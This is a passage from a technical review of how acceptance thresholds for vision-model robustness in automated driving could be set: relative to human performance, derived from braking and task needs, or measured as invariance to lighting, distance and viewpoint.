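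The requirements also ranked the models differently from the corruption benchmarks. On JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 images, the network RLAT came first of seven on the benchmark but fifth on correctness preservation. Another, RLATAugMixNoJSD, came second on both of those measures but last on prediction preservation, where it kept 93.65 percent of its answers, short of the required 99.9 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute such differences to the benchmark images, which cluster at certain levels of visual change. I'd ignore most of the reordering among the ImageNet networks, because their six prediction gaps under noise differ by at most 0.0013, well below ResNet50's standard deviation.

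### People and networks under distortion since 2018

The human range was once clearly a demanding target. In 2018, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues tested people and three well-known networks on 12 kinds of distortion (*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*), and people were more robust on nearly all of them. Networks trained on a distortion beat people on that distortion but did very badly on others. One trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) performed at chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Comparing networks with people was a good way to catch this kind of narrow training. By 2021, a follow-up from the same line of research had found that the gap between people and networks was narrowing.

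Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the 2022 work to 7,718 participants, 14 corruptions and 16 object categories. They found that ImageNet-C covers only 33 to 59 percent of the visual-change scale, depending on the corruption. They also dropped the cut-off and compared people with models along the whole scale, using

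index = 1 − (people's average lead) / (people's average accuracy)

People's lead over the model counts as zero wherever the model is more accurate, so a model can't make up for doing worse than people on light blur by doing better on heavy blur. If people's accuracy averages 0.80 and their lead averages 0.08, the index is 0.90. No network matched human accuracy over the full range, and the largest gaps were for blur. With Gaussian noise, three networks were more accurate than people once visual change passed 0.85, where most people could make out little.

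A year later the picture had changed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argued that networks trained on images from the web have already seen blur and compression, so they invented six distortions that hardly ever occur there. One brightens and darkens alternate squares of the image like a checkerboard, another shifts strips of it sideways ("glitched"), and a third covers it with small patches of other pictures ("stickers"). Nineteen students classified the images in a darkened laboratory. The figures are percentages correct, averaged over five intensities:

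| | All six distortions | Luminance checkerboard | Glitched | Stickers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average person | 47.0 | 53.1 | 71.0 | 29.1 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 63.4 | 78.7 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 80.1 | 65.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 84.4 | 46.2 | 38.1 |
| EVA-G (image classifier) | 67.5 | 97.2 | 70.8 | 53.4 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general models from 2024 that take both images and text, and their successors may well do better. Both beat the average person overall but did worse than the average person on glitched images. The students had 2.5 seconds per image, more than ten times as long as the participants in the other experiments, so a rushed glance doesn't explain the result. A model can now do much better than people on one distortion and much worse on another, so a single claim of "human-level robustness" is nearly useless to an approver.

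People still outperform newer vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) on two benchmarks, but these test skills other than recognition. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether they can name the distortion in an image. People got 65.7 percent right by majority vote, the best model 61.9 and GPT-5.4 51.6, though the human figure comes from only 233 images and could plausibly be as low as 59. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that people notice smaller changes than the best model does, including changes of angle and distance. A model doesn't need to notice a slight blur to find pedestrians, so an approver can learn little about recognition from either result.

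### Night, and what a camera can see

The rule doesn't apply once people begin to struggle, and people see badly at night. In the example with four light levels, the detector missed one pedestrian in five on an unlit road without breaking the human rule. The rule may leave out many other conditions too. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed human data on 65 distortion settings and found only 7 at which accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy on undistorted images. In 54 of the 65, people still did better than chance. So in at least 47 settings people had lost some accuracy but could still recognise something, and a rule limited to conditions where people lose no accuracy would not cover those settings.

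Defenders of the rule can fix this by comparing the model with people at every level, as Shen and colleagues do, instead of stopping at the first significant drop. The revised rule requires a recall of at least 0.85 on the unlit road in the example, so the detector fails with 0.80. But a detector that misses 15 of every 100 pedestrians would pass, because people miss as many.

A camera may also detect things people can't see. A thermal camera can show a pedestrian in complete darkness, and it would be strange to excuse its detector for missing the pedestrian because a driver would have too. In the luminance tests, which used ordinary images, the best classifiers also outperformed people, scoring above 97 percent while the average person scored 53. Those tests used a checkerboard of light and dark squares, however, so the result may not carry over to a road at night. It is sensible to treat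 human performance as a minimum and let an approver ask for more where the sensor allows it.

But she should be careful about how the model gets its extra accuracy. At the higher intensities, the stickers in LAION-C cover around 90 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models rely on what remains of the background. A network that infers a boat from a patch of water will wrongly report one on an empty lake. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, went further and altered images so heavily that people should no longer recognise them, while the model still classified them correctly. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy stayed at 100 percent, while the accuracy of a second network that stood in for human viewers fell to about 49 percent. Only five people took part in the check on real viewers, so the size of the gap between the model and people is uncertain.

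The night comparison has another problem, which better statistics won't fix. The participants looked at the camera's photographs, while a driver looks at the road with eyes that have adapted to the dark and has time for a second glance. If a cheap camera records a dim street as solid black, people who see only the photograph will fail too, and under the rule it won't count against the model when it misses someone a driver would have seen. An approver who wants to know whether the model can replace a driver has to test people at the scene as well, or set a separate requirement for the camera.

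### How far a human limit carries over

The published limits apply to one task, deciding whether a photograph shows a car, and to one set of images. Hu and colleagues checked that random subsets of their ImageNet photographs gave the same curves, so an engineer can reuse a limit for new images of the same kind. Other kinds of images need their own limits. For example, the limit for JPEG compression falls from 0.94 on ImageNet to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

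New experiments with people cost money, but may cost less than expected. Shen and colleagues found that people's accuracy declined in much the same way across four kinds of noise, and in much the same way across five kinds of blur, so one experiment can cover a whole group. The networks reacted differently to different kinds of noise, so testers would still have to run the model on each kind.

Distance and viewpoint are harder. VIF compares the original with a copy in which everything is still in the same place, so it can't score a photograph taken from two metres to the left. The table of limits therefore leaves out two of the nuisances that matter most on a road. Xu and colleagues offer a way round this, because their scale uses only people's accuracy:

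score = (mean logit on changed images − mean logit on originals) / (standard deviation on originals)

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 100 percent. If accuracy drops from 95 to 80 percent and the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5 ≈ −3.1. In principle, the score works for a change of viewpoint as well as for blur. But someone has to test people on every change at every level, because there is no formula to predict the score from the image.

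### Equal accuracy, different errors

A model can match people's accuracy throughout the range and still fail on images that people find easy. Researchers measure the overlap with error consistency,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model each get 10 of 100 images wrong and four of those are the same, then p_o = 0.88, p_e = 0.82 and κ = 0.33. Identical errors would give 1. Li and colleagues found values of no more than about 0.45 between people and models, including models that were more accurate than people.

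Xu and colleagues found that the ranking depends on difficulty. Under moderate distortion, vision transformers made the least human-like errors, although they were often the most accurate. Under severe distortion, the older convolutional networks were the least human-like, and their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under blur and uniform noise. The vision-language models CLIP and BLIP were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

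If a driver supervises the system, it helps for the two to make different errors, because both miss only four of the 100 objects in the example above. But if the system has replaced the driver, six of the ten people it misses are ones the driver would have seen, and they had good reason to think they were visible.

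## The case for thresholds derived from task success

The third position works back from the car's task to how far away, how quickly and how reliably the vision model must recognise things. A missed pedestrian matters because the car may hit her. If the detector misses her in one frame at 80 m but finds her in the next, the car brakes as it would have done anyway. But she is in danger if the detector keeps missing her once she is within 30 m, even if it is accurate on average or a driver would have missed her too.

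The other two positions base the required performance on the model's own score in good conditions, which can't show whether a two-point loss is harmless or deadly. In the example with four light levels, the task needed a recall of 0.93. Anyone who takes the third position has to spend most of their effort explaining where such a number comes from.

### The Johnson criteria

Engineers derived thresholds from tasks long before neural networks. In the 1950s the military was developing image intensifiers, which amplify faint light so that soldiers can see at night, and it needed to know the range at which they were useful. In 1958 John Johnson published an answer based on experiments that measured the finest pattern of bars observers could resolve through a device and how well they could make out military targets through it. He expressed each task's difficulty as the number of line pairs (one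 dark bar and one light bar) that an observer had to be able to resolve across the target, usually across its smallest dimension.

A line pair takes up two pixels in a digital image. The last column applies the criteria to a person 0.5 m wide, seen by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels:

| Task | Line pairs | Pixels | Greatest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection (something is there) | 1 | 2 | 250 m |
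| Orientation (which way it lies) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 179 m |
| Recognition (a person, not a car) | 4 | 8 | 62 m |
| Identification (which person) | 6.4 | 12.8 | 39 m |

An observer succeeds half the time at these distances. The camera, the person and the light are the same in every row, yet an observer can notice someone from six times as far away as they can tell who it is. A success rate of one half is far too low for braking, but the criteria specify a task, a range and a level of performance, unlike a requirement such as "must work at night".

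The Johnson criteria measured image quality badly, however. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call them "fundamentally flawed" because they consider only the finest detail a device can resolve. Two devices with the same resolution limit get the same rating even if one shows all the coarser shapes with much more contrast. The setting also affects performance, since a tank among bushes is harder to find than one in an empty field, however good the device. Sandia National Laboratories' *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* describes how later models added weather, scene content and the placement of the object.

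### How the task fixes the need for viewpoint invariance

Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object-recognition task*, showed that the number of views a model must know to recognise an object from any side depends on the other objects in the task and the accuracy required.

Tjan and Legge used an ideal observer, a program that knows every permitted view of every object and makes the statistically best guess from a noisy image. No other program could do better on average, so its mistakes reflect the difficulty of the task. They permitted 8 views of each object, then 16, and so on up to 24,576, each time measuring how strong the image had to be relative to the noise for the observer to be right 79 percent of the time. The required strength rose at first, because extra views gave the observer more possibilities to confuse, and then levelled off. The number of views at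 which it levelled off is the view complexity of the task, and if this number is low, a few views can stand in for all the rest.

Every task involved three objects. The view complexity was 700 for simple geometric shapes, 920 for parts of a car's suspension and 3,400 for upright faces. For bent wires it was above 25,000, the most the researchers could measure.

The number of views needed to recognise an object depends on the other objects in the set. A bent wire seems very hard to recognise from a new angle, but 12 views were enough when the other objects were a wedge and a cylinder, since a wire doesn't look like a wedge from any side. A cone needed 65 views alongside a wedge and a cylinder, and 420 when a pyramid replaced the cylinder. The number also depends on the accuracy required. The geometric shapes needed 50 views for 40 percent correct, which is barely better than guessing among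 three, and 2,100 views for 95 percent.

These numbers describe an ideal observer looking at small images of three objects that never changed size or position, so nobody should copy them into a specification for a neural network. But the dependence on context comes from the task, so it applies to networks too. To work out how much viewpoint tolerance a traffic-cone detector needs, a developer must know what else stands beside the road and how often the detector is allowed to be wrong.

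### From a stop sign to a number of pixels

For a car approaching a stop sign, the calculation starts with physics. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calculate the stopping distance as

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and dividing by 3.6 converts km/h into metres per second. The second term is the braking distance. Its 250 is a rounded value of 2 × 9.81 × 3.6², which combines gravity with the same conversion of units.

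At 48.29 km/h (30 mph) and with a reaction time of one second, the car covers 13.4 m before it starts to brake. On dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.75, it needs another 12.4 m, for a total of 25.84 m. On wet asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, braking takes 37.3 m and the total is 50.72 m.

With the camera from the earlier examples, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 66 pixels high at 25.84 m and 34 pixels high at 50.72 m. On the wet road, the detector therefore has to recognise her at about half the pixel height, just above the 30 pixels at which human annotators began to have trouble. Rain also degrades the image, which weakens the model when the requirement is stricter. The other two positions don't account for this because they rely only on the image, which contains no information about braking distance.

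The result depends heavily on friction. Vassilev and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt, and their formula describes a comfortable stop. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) cites braking tests in which emergency stops reached a deceleration of at least 7 m/s² even on wet roads. At that rate the car needs only about 26 m, hardly more than on a dry road in the first calculation, and the pedestrian is 65 pixels high. So an approver who reads "34 pixels in the wet" in a specification should ask which tyres, road surface and kind of stop the engineer assumed.

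The threshold also depends on reaction time. If the system takes two seconds to react instead of one, the stopping distance on a dry road grows to 39 m and the pedestrian's image shrinks to 43 pixels. A larger model that recognises pedestrians at smaller image sizes but takes longer may therefore be no improvement.

### The safety quadrant

Vassilev and colleagues used the dry stopping distance to judge detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. A simulated car drove towards a stop sign at a constant 30 mph, and five detectors processed each image from its camera. All five were trained on a general collection of photographs, with no special training for driving. Each detector gave a confidence between 0 and 1 that the image contained a stop sign, and the researchers set any confidence below 0.20 to zero. They then calculated the mean of the five values and used the standard deviation to measure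 disagreement.

On a plot of mean confidence against distance, the safe region, which the researchers call the safety quadrant, is where the mean is at least 0.75 and the car is still farther away than its stopping distance, set at 25.55 m in the experiments. Mean confidence must reach 0.75 before the car reaches the stopping distance, and must not fall back below 0.75 as the car gets closer.

The first set of experiments combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather, more kinds of obstruction, and signs with graffiti or altered colours. Many of the scenarios went well. Among the weather variables, fog and a low sun had the largest effect, and confidence generally fell with distance. In one scenario with an altered sign, thick fog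 and a low sun, mean confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.02.

However, the failures that the paper describes in detail are weak evidence about the effect of weather, because all of them involved another problem. In the four from the first set, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. The weather was clear in one of these, but mean confidence was still nearly zero at 25.55 m and didn't reach 0.75 until the car was within about 13.5 m. So hiding part of the sign was enough to cause a failure without rain or fog.

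The researchers also drove a real car twice while a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 25 mph, mean confidence was about zero at the stopping distance of 19 m and did not pass 0.75 until just before 13 m. The standard deviation was small because all five detectors missed the sign together. A system that takes a vote among detectors would have missed it too.

The quadrant has some weaknesses as an acceptance threshold. The researchers scored rainy scenarios against the stopping distance for a dry road, so a scenario could pass at 26 m even though, by their own calculation, the car would need almost 51 m to stop in the wet. The simulator also simplifies the weather and leaves motion blur out of its images.

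A mean confidence of 0.75 also doesn't imply that the system detects the sign three times out of four. Four detectors with a confidence of 0.94 and one with zero average about 0.75, as do five detectors at 0.75 each. If a car brakes whenever its single detector is more than 0.5 confident, a steady confidence of 0.6 would stop it every time but fail the 0.75 threshold. Measuring a detection rate requires repeating the approach many times and counting how often the system recognises the sign before the stopping distance. The stopping distance in this study follows from physics, but the 0.75 came from common practice in the field, and Vassilev and colleagues say that it isn't a universal safety benchmark.

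### From a permitted crash rate to a miss rate

The threshold has to come from a decision about risk. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes how to derive it. Engineers list the situations the system can meet within its operational design domain. For each one, they ask what crash a perception error could cause and how much of that risk is reasonable. From this they derive what the system has to perceive, from what distance, how quickly, and with how much uncertainty. For example, they include large potholes, which can cause a crash, but not slight roughness, which affects only comfort.

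The numbers in this example are invented, since Czarnecki and Salay don't give a numerical example. Suppose a regulator accepts one pedestrian collision caused by missed detections per 100 million km. If the car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 km, it has 100,000 encounters for each permitted collision. Suppose also that when the system fails to detect a pedestrian in time, the pedestrian gets out of the way or someone else prevents the crash nine times out of ten. The system may then miss ten pedestrians in 100,000 encounters, or 1 in 10,000.

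The engineer can challenge every step of this calculation, which is an advantage over a number taken from common practice. If pedestrians are in the way twice as often as assumed, the permitted miss rate halves. The threshold also determines how much testing is needed. Demonstrating a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a single complete miss.

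However, an overall budget, like an average recall, can hide poor performance in one condition. If 2 percent of the encounters happen on unlit roads, a detector that never failed elsewhere could miss one person in 200 there and still meet the target. A person walking on such a road would face 50 times the average risk of being missed. Czarnecki and Salay ask for bounds in each driving situation, and an approver should insist on them, including a separate limit for unlit roads.

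The framework also treats the test-set score as only one part of the evidence. Perception may be worse in use than on the test set if the test images leave out some situations, the labellers disagreed about what counts as a pedestrian, or the cameras on the finished cars are slightly misaligned. A detector with a measured miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 therefore has no margin for these problems.

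### Which objects count

A detector can also miss many objects without any effect on safety, such as a parked car on the far side of a barrier. Mori and colleagues propose a test for motorways: an object is relevant if it could change the set of safe paths open to the car. For a vehicle ahead in the same direction, this comes down to a comparison of stopping distances. The vehicle is relevant if

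gap ≤ (longest distance our car may need to stop) − (shortest distance in which the vehicle ahead can stop)

where the gap is measured between the two vehicles' outer edges. They assume that the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s², that our car can manage only 7 m/s², and that it takes 1.5 seconds to react. They also assume that our car accelerates at 10 m/s² during those 1.5 seconds, because nothing in the requirements rules it out. If both vehicles are travelling at 130 km/h, our car may need 252 m and the vehicle ahead 65 m, so anything within 187 m is relevant. If our car simply holds its speed while it reacts, the figure drops to 82 m. More than half of the required range therefore comes from one very cautious assumption.

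In recorded traffic from German motorways, vehicles ahead were relevant up to about 250 m away, and the distance rose to as much as 400 m in other situations, such as merging in front of faster traffic. A car 1.5 m high at 250 m is only 6 pixels tall for the camera in the earlier examples. That is three line pairs, too few for a 50% chance of recognising it as a car by Johnson's criteria. A task-based threshold can therefore rule out the camera for motorway use before anyone has tested a model. People often think of such thresholds as the lenient choice, as they were at dusk in the example with four light levels.

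Benchmarks usually set their limits differently. KITTI, a widely used collection of driving recordings, leaves out objects below a certain height in the image, and nuScenes, another such collection, sets a maximum distance for each type of object. Both limits are the same at every speed, so a good score may not reflect how well a model detects the vehicles that matter at 130 km/h.

Relevance can also be part of the score. The metric in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a conference in 2020) predicts where each road user will be during the time the car needs to brake, plus 10%. If the detector has missed someone who is predicted to come too close, the score is multiplied by a factor that reflects how bad the collision would be: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious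 injuries and 0 for a probable death.

In one KITTI scene, where the researchers had raised the speeds to create a possible collision, a detector found five of the nine objects (56 percent recall) and made no false detections (100 percent precision). But one of the four objects it missed was a cyclist on a collision course, so its safety score was zero. On a simulated country road, by contrast, a detector called RRC had a recall of only 0.14. Its safety score was still 0.79, about the same as that of a detector with a recall of 0.60, because an object that the detectors rarely found was too far away to matter.

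The ranking is more useful than the score. The values 0.75 and 0.5 come from dividing the scale into equal steps, so nobody can convert a score of 0.79 into crashes per million kilometres.

### Rules over several frames

A car decides to stop based on a sequence of images, so its requirements should refer to sequences too. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal language for rules about what a system perceives over time. A program can check these rules against recordings. One rule requires the system to give each new object a class, such as "cyclist", within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. In a short KITTI sequence, the system broke this rule by changing a cyclist's class to "pedestrian" in the third frame. Nobody has to label the video to check that a class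 stays the same.

If that is too strict, they suggest requiring the right class in at least four frames out of five. A detector that is right in 90 percent of frames, with independent errors, gets all five right 59 percent of the time and at least four right 92 percent of the time. The four-of-five rule ignores a brief flicker that wouldn't affect the braking, but still catches a detector that keeps changing its answer. However, five frames take 0.2 seconds at 25 frames per second, and a car at 48 km/h travels 2.7 m in that time. The engineer has to add this delay to the reaction time.

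Rules that cover several frames make weak detectors look very good if the tester assumes that misses are independent. Take a detector that misses the pedestrian in 20 percent of frames and has ten chances to find her. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing her all ten times is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million, which is a thousand times lower than the 1 in 10,000 in the invented example. If the misses always occur together, the detector misses her in either all ten frames or none, and the probability of missing her all ten times is 1 in 5.

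Real detectors are somewhere in between, but even a little dependence makes the calculation badly wrong. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 100 wears a dark coat in front of a dark wall and the detector never detects her, while for everyone else it misses 19.2 percent of frames independently. It still misses 20 percent of frames overall, but it now misses about 1 pedestrian in 100 in every frame. That is 100,000 times the rate in the first calculation and 100 times the rate the target allows.

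Misses are likely to occur together. Ten frames at 25 per second last 0.4 seconds, and the car moves about 5 m in that time. The coat, the wall and the glare are the same in the tenth frame as in the first. In the simulated drive past the ambulance, the detectors missed the sign in frame after frame until it was too late.

A per-frame recall of 0.80 may be excellent or terrible, depending on which frames the system missed. The tester should therefore count encounters instead of frames, and record whether the system recognised each person while there was still enough distance to stop.

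### Moving thresholds, reused models and lucky stops

Critics can object that the threshold changes with the speed, the road surface and the planner, the software that decides how the car should move. If a new version of the planner takes half a second longer to react, the car needs another 6.7 m to stop from 48 km/h, and a detector that passed before may now fail even though it hasn't changed.

The requirement does depend on speed, and one that ignored speed would be wrong for most speeds. This means the engineer can meet it by limiting the car's speed as well as by improving the detector. If her detector works down to 30 pixels, it recognises pedestrians from about 57 m. With the friction values in the NIST study, the car can stop within that distance from 80 km/h on a dry road and from 51 km/h on a wet one, so she could make the car slow down in the rain instead of improving the detector.

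One way to find out which perception errors matter is to feed errors into a planner and see what it does, but Mori and colleagues point out that the results hold only for that planner. They instead use the minimum that traffic law and physics require of any planner, so the threshold still holds after a software update as long as the new version reacts and brakes at least as well as they assumed. This makes the required range longer, as the difference between 82 m and 187 m shows.

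The objection about reused models is more serious, because the developer of a backbone has no single task from which to derive a threshold. The developer could publish how accuracy declines as pixel height falls and as noise and blur increase, so that users can compare the results with what their own tasks need. A delivery robot at 6 km/h stops within 2 m on dry pavement, so its developer can accept a decline at long range that would rule the network out for a car. But this helps users more than the backbone's developer, who is still better off seeking as much invariance as possible.

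A car that fails to see a pedestrian can still succeed at its task by luck, if she steps back and it passes safely. In the invented example this happens nine times out of ten, so a record of collisions would miss most of the failures. Judging whether the system recognised her in time would catch them, even when nothing went wrong. In the NIST drive at 10 mph, mean confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 m from the sign, and recovered by 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. A person was driving and nothing happened, but Vassilev and colleagues still count the drop as unsafe because a planner might have released the brakes when the sign seemed to disappear.

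Judging recognition instead of collisions means setting a requirement on perception again, though, and even a carefully derived requirement can be wrong. Only trials in which the model's output steers the vehicle, such as those with taxiing aircraft and small robots, can test whether a system that meets the requirement also succeeds at the task.

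## How invariant current models are to lighting, distance and viewpoint

An accurate model that lost almost nothing when the light, distance or viewpoint changed would pass under all three positions, so there would be little to argue about. The best way to measure how close current models come to this is to keep the object fixed and change one factor at a time. Ordinary photographs can't isolate a single factor, because a photo taken at night usually also shows a different street and different people from one taken during the day.

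### Seven million rendered images

In the earlier baseline study, Ibrahim and colleagues rendered more than 7 million images of three-dimensional computer models in front of photographs. The models covered 54 kinds of object, with 50 of each kind. They varied one factor at a time and held the others at standard values, such as upright for pose. They used 101 evenly spaced values each for pose, position, size and lighting colour, and 25 backgrounds.

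One study tested 11 pre-trained networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, CLIP (which learns from images with captions) and MAE (which learns by filling in hidden parts of images). After further training on standard views, the networks correctly classified 82.7 percent of new objects shown in standard views. Accuracy fell by 50 percentage points, to about 33 percent, when the pose changed. It fell by 22 points when the background changed, 20 when the size changed, 6 when the position changed and 3 when the colour of the light changed.

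Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this order reflects how developers train networks. Developers routinely shift training images and change their colours, which only requires altering pixels, but showing the back of a chair requires another photograph or a three-dimensional model. The small loss for lighting comes only from changes in the light's colour, so it doesn't show how well the networks cope with darkness.

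Retraining a whole network gives slightly better accuracy in unusual poses than training only a linear classifier on its output. Retrained networks score 82.7 percent on standard views and lose an average of 50 points when the pose changes, while linear classifiers score 72.3 percent and lose 42. Subtracting the losses gives 32.7 percent accuracy in other poses for the retrained networks and 30.2 percent for the linear classifiers. The researchers concluded from the larger loss that retraining makes a network less robust, but a threshold based on losses would favour the linear classifiers, which are less accurate in both standard and unusual poses.

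### How many training examples have to vary

The obvious remedy is to include varied images in training, but a few of them can do harm. These are the results for one retrained vision transformer, by the share of training objects that appeared under varied conditions:

| Share of training objects that varied | Accuracy when light colour changes | Accuracy when pose changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 37% |
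| 5% | 52% | 40% |
| 25% | 73% | 61% |
| 50% | 77% | 68% |
| 95% | 82% | 74% |

The network performed well under coloured light, but its performance dropped after the researchers trained it on a few objects in coloured light. They attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the network learned details of those few objects that didn't apply to others. For some factors, the losses came close to their minimum once half of the training objects varied in that factor. Pose and size needed more variation than position and light colour.

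Robustness to one factor carried over only weakly to others. When half of the objects varied in one factor, the losses for the other factors changed by an average of 1 to 3 points. Robustness carried over even less between classes of object. When only half of the 54 classes varied in training, the loss was on average 50 points larger for the other half, and 60 points larger for pose. Jang and colleagues found the same problem with blur. A developer who collects night images of pedestrians but not of cyclists may therefore get a detector that is worse at finding cyclists at night than if she had collected no night images.

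### Photographs under controlled light

For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed 100 scenes of real objects in a blacked-out room. Each scene had two to five objects of one kind, such as cups or laptops, on a plain grey cloth. They lit each scene at 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day, and at 10 lux, roughly twilight. Under each light, they photographed it from a tripod at every combination of 18 shutter speeds, 7 sensitivity settings (ISO) and 5 apertures. After they discarded images that were almost entirely black or white, 37,558 photographs remained.

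Many combinations produce equally bright images. Photographers summarise them as an exposure value,

EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

where N is the aperture number and t the exposure time in seconds. An aperture of 8, an exposure of 1/30 of a second and ISO 100 give an EV of about 11, which was right for the scenes at 1,000 lux. Each step up, called a stop, halves the brightness of the image. At 10 lux the right value was 5, six stops lower, so the camera needed 64 times the exposure time, about two seconds, or 64 times the amplification.

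The objects in these scenes stood still, so the two-second exposure did not blur them. A car at 48 km/h travels about 27 m in that time, so its camera has to keep the exposure short and amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise. The losses in this experiment therefore probably understate those on a dark road.

The 23 image classifiers did best within two stops of the correct exposure. In that range, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or exceeded their ImageNet accuracy. Averaged over all exposures, 21 of the 23 fell short of their ImageNet accuracy by 10 to 50 percent. The 16 object detectors lost accuracy faster than the classifiers, even within the well-exposed range. They usually placed boxes fairly accurately, and most of the added error came from missing or misclassifying objects.

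Kotseruba and Tsotsos also compared 13 vision-language models with 43 people, who saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and then named or counted the objects. Across all exposures, people were right 66 percent of the time and the best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, was right 77 percent of the time. But on well-exposed photographs, people reached 89 percent and the best three models 77 to 80 percent. People's average was low because they could only guess when photographs were more than three stops too dark. When photographs were too bright, people stayed accurate and outperformed nearly all the models. A threshold based on human performance would therefore allow most of the models' losses on dark images but not on bright ones. Model answers in the wrong format also counted as errors, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with vision.

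The models were also inconsistent on photographs that looked practically identical. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped photographs of the same scene with the same exposure and counted a group as unstable if the standard deviation of the model's results exceeded their mean. Even the five best classifiers were unstable on nearly 10 percent of groups. If each result is either right (1) or wrong (0), the ratio of standard deviation to mean is √((1 − p) / p), where p is the share of the group the model gets right. This ratio exceeds 1 only when p is below one half, so a model that recognises a laptop in 60 percent of near-identical photographs counts as stable. The measure therefore understates instability.

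### Camera settings in the training data

Kotseruba and Tsotsos suspect that the models' training images explain part of the loss. They examined 13 widely used datasets and found complete camera settings for about 45 million of the 980 million images they could download. Cameras had set the exposure automatically in 72 percent of the images with settings, and most were taken in well-lit places. The settings cluster tightly around certain values, such as shutter speeds of 1/30, 1/60 and 1/125 of a second, which Kotseruba and Tsotsos call capture bias. The models do best at the exposures most common in these datasets.

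That match doesn't prove that the training data caused the losses, because an almost black photograph contains less information whatever the model has learned. The overexposed photographs are better evidence, because people could still recognise the objects in them, so the models failed to use information that was there.

The age of the images also affects accuracy. Most ImageNet photographs date from before 2009, and many classifiers correctly identified fewer than 30 percent of the modern phones, often labeling them as iPods. An engineer who saw only the total score could easily blame the lighting for these errors.

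Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, tested the effects of darkness and noise separately. They darkened 3,911 views of furnished homes to five levels, making one version with simulated sensor noise and one without at each level. At the darkest level, the scene has 1/512 of its original light. In the noise-free version, the value of a white pixel falls from 255 to 15, leaving 16 shades of grey. They asked vision-language models simple questions about the images, such as whether there was a cushion. Every model they tested did worse as the light fell and as noise increased. Brightening the images with software first improved accuracy at some light levels but never restored it to what it was in good light.

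### Distance and size

A distant object takes up less of the image and leaves more room for the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested this on 18 versions of CLIP and SigLIP, a later model of the same type. They used an image-editing model to put objects from photographs in 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 different backgrounds each, then changed the object's size, viewpoint or position. Average accuracy across the 18 models was 59.0 percent when only the background had been replaced, and 31.1 percent when the object's size was changed as well.

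When the object's size changed, the share of one large model's errors that the researchers traced to the background also rose, from 16 to 30 percent. The model relied more on the surroundings when it had less of the object to go on. A pedestrian detector with this weakness might detect distant people well at crossings but poorly on a motorway.

Results from driving scenes are similar. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) reports that small models get worse with distance even on questions where people don't. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces the problem inside such models by training simple linear classifiers to tell from a network's internal activity whether an object was present. Classifiers using the middle and later layers of the part that processes the image were almost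 always right at 5 to 20 m but less accurate at 30 to 50 m. Those using the part that processes language lost less accuracy with distance, probably because that part also receives the question, which specifies what to look for.

Backbones also differ more on distant objects, which look smaller in the image. *AVA-Bench* (2025) finds that backbones differ more in how well they locate objects as the objects get smaller. An approver who compares two backbones on large, central objects may miss that one is much better at 50 m.

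### Unusual viewpoints

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed people and models 51 rendered objects, upright and rotated, without backgrounds, and asked them to choose between two names for each. Five vision networks averaged 99.6 percent accuracy on upright objects and 67.1 percent on rotated ones. People with unlimited time identified 98.9 percent of the rotated objects correctly.

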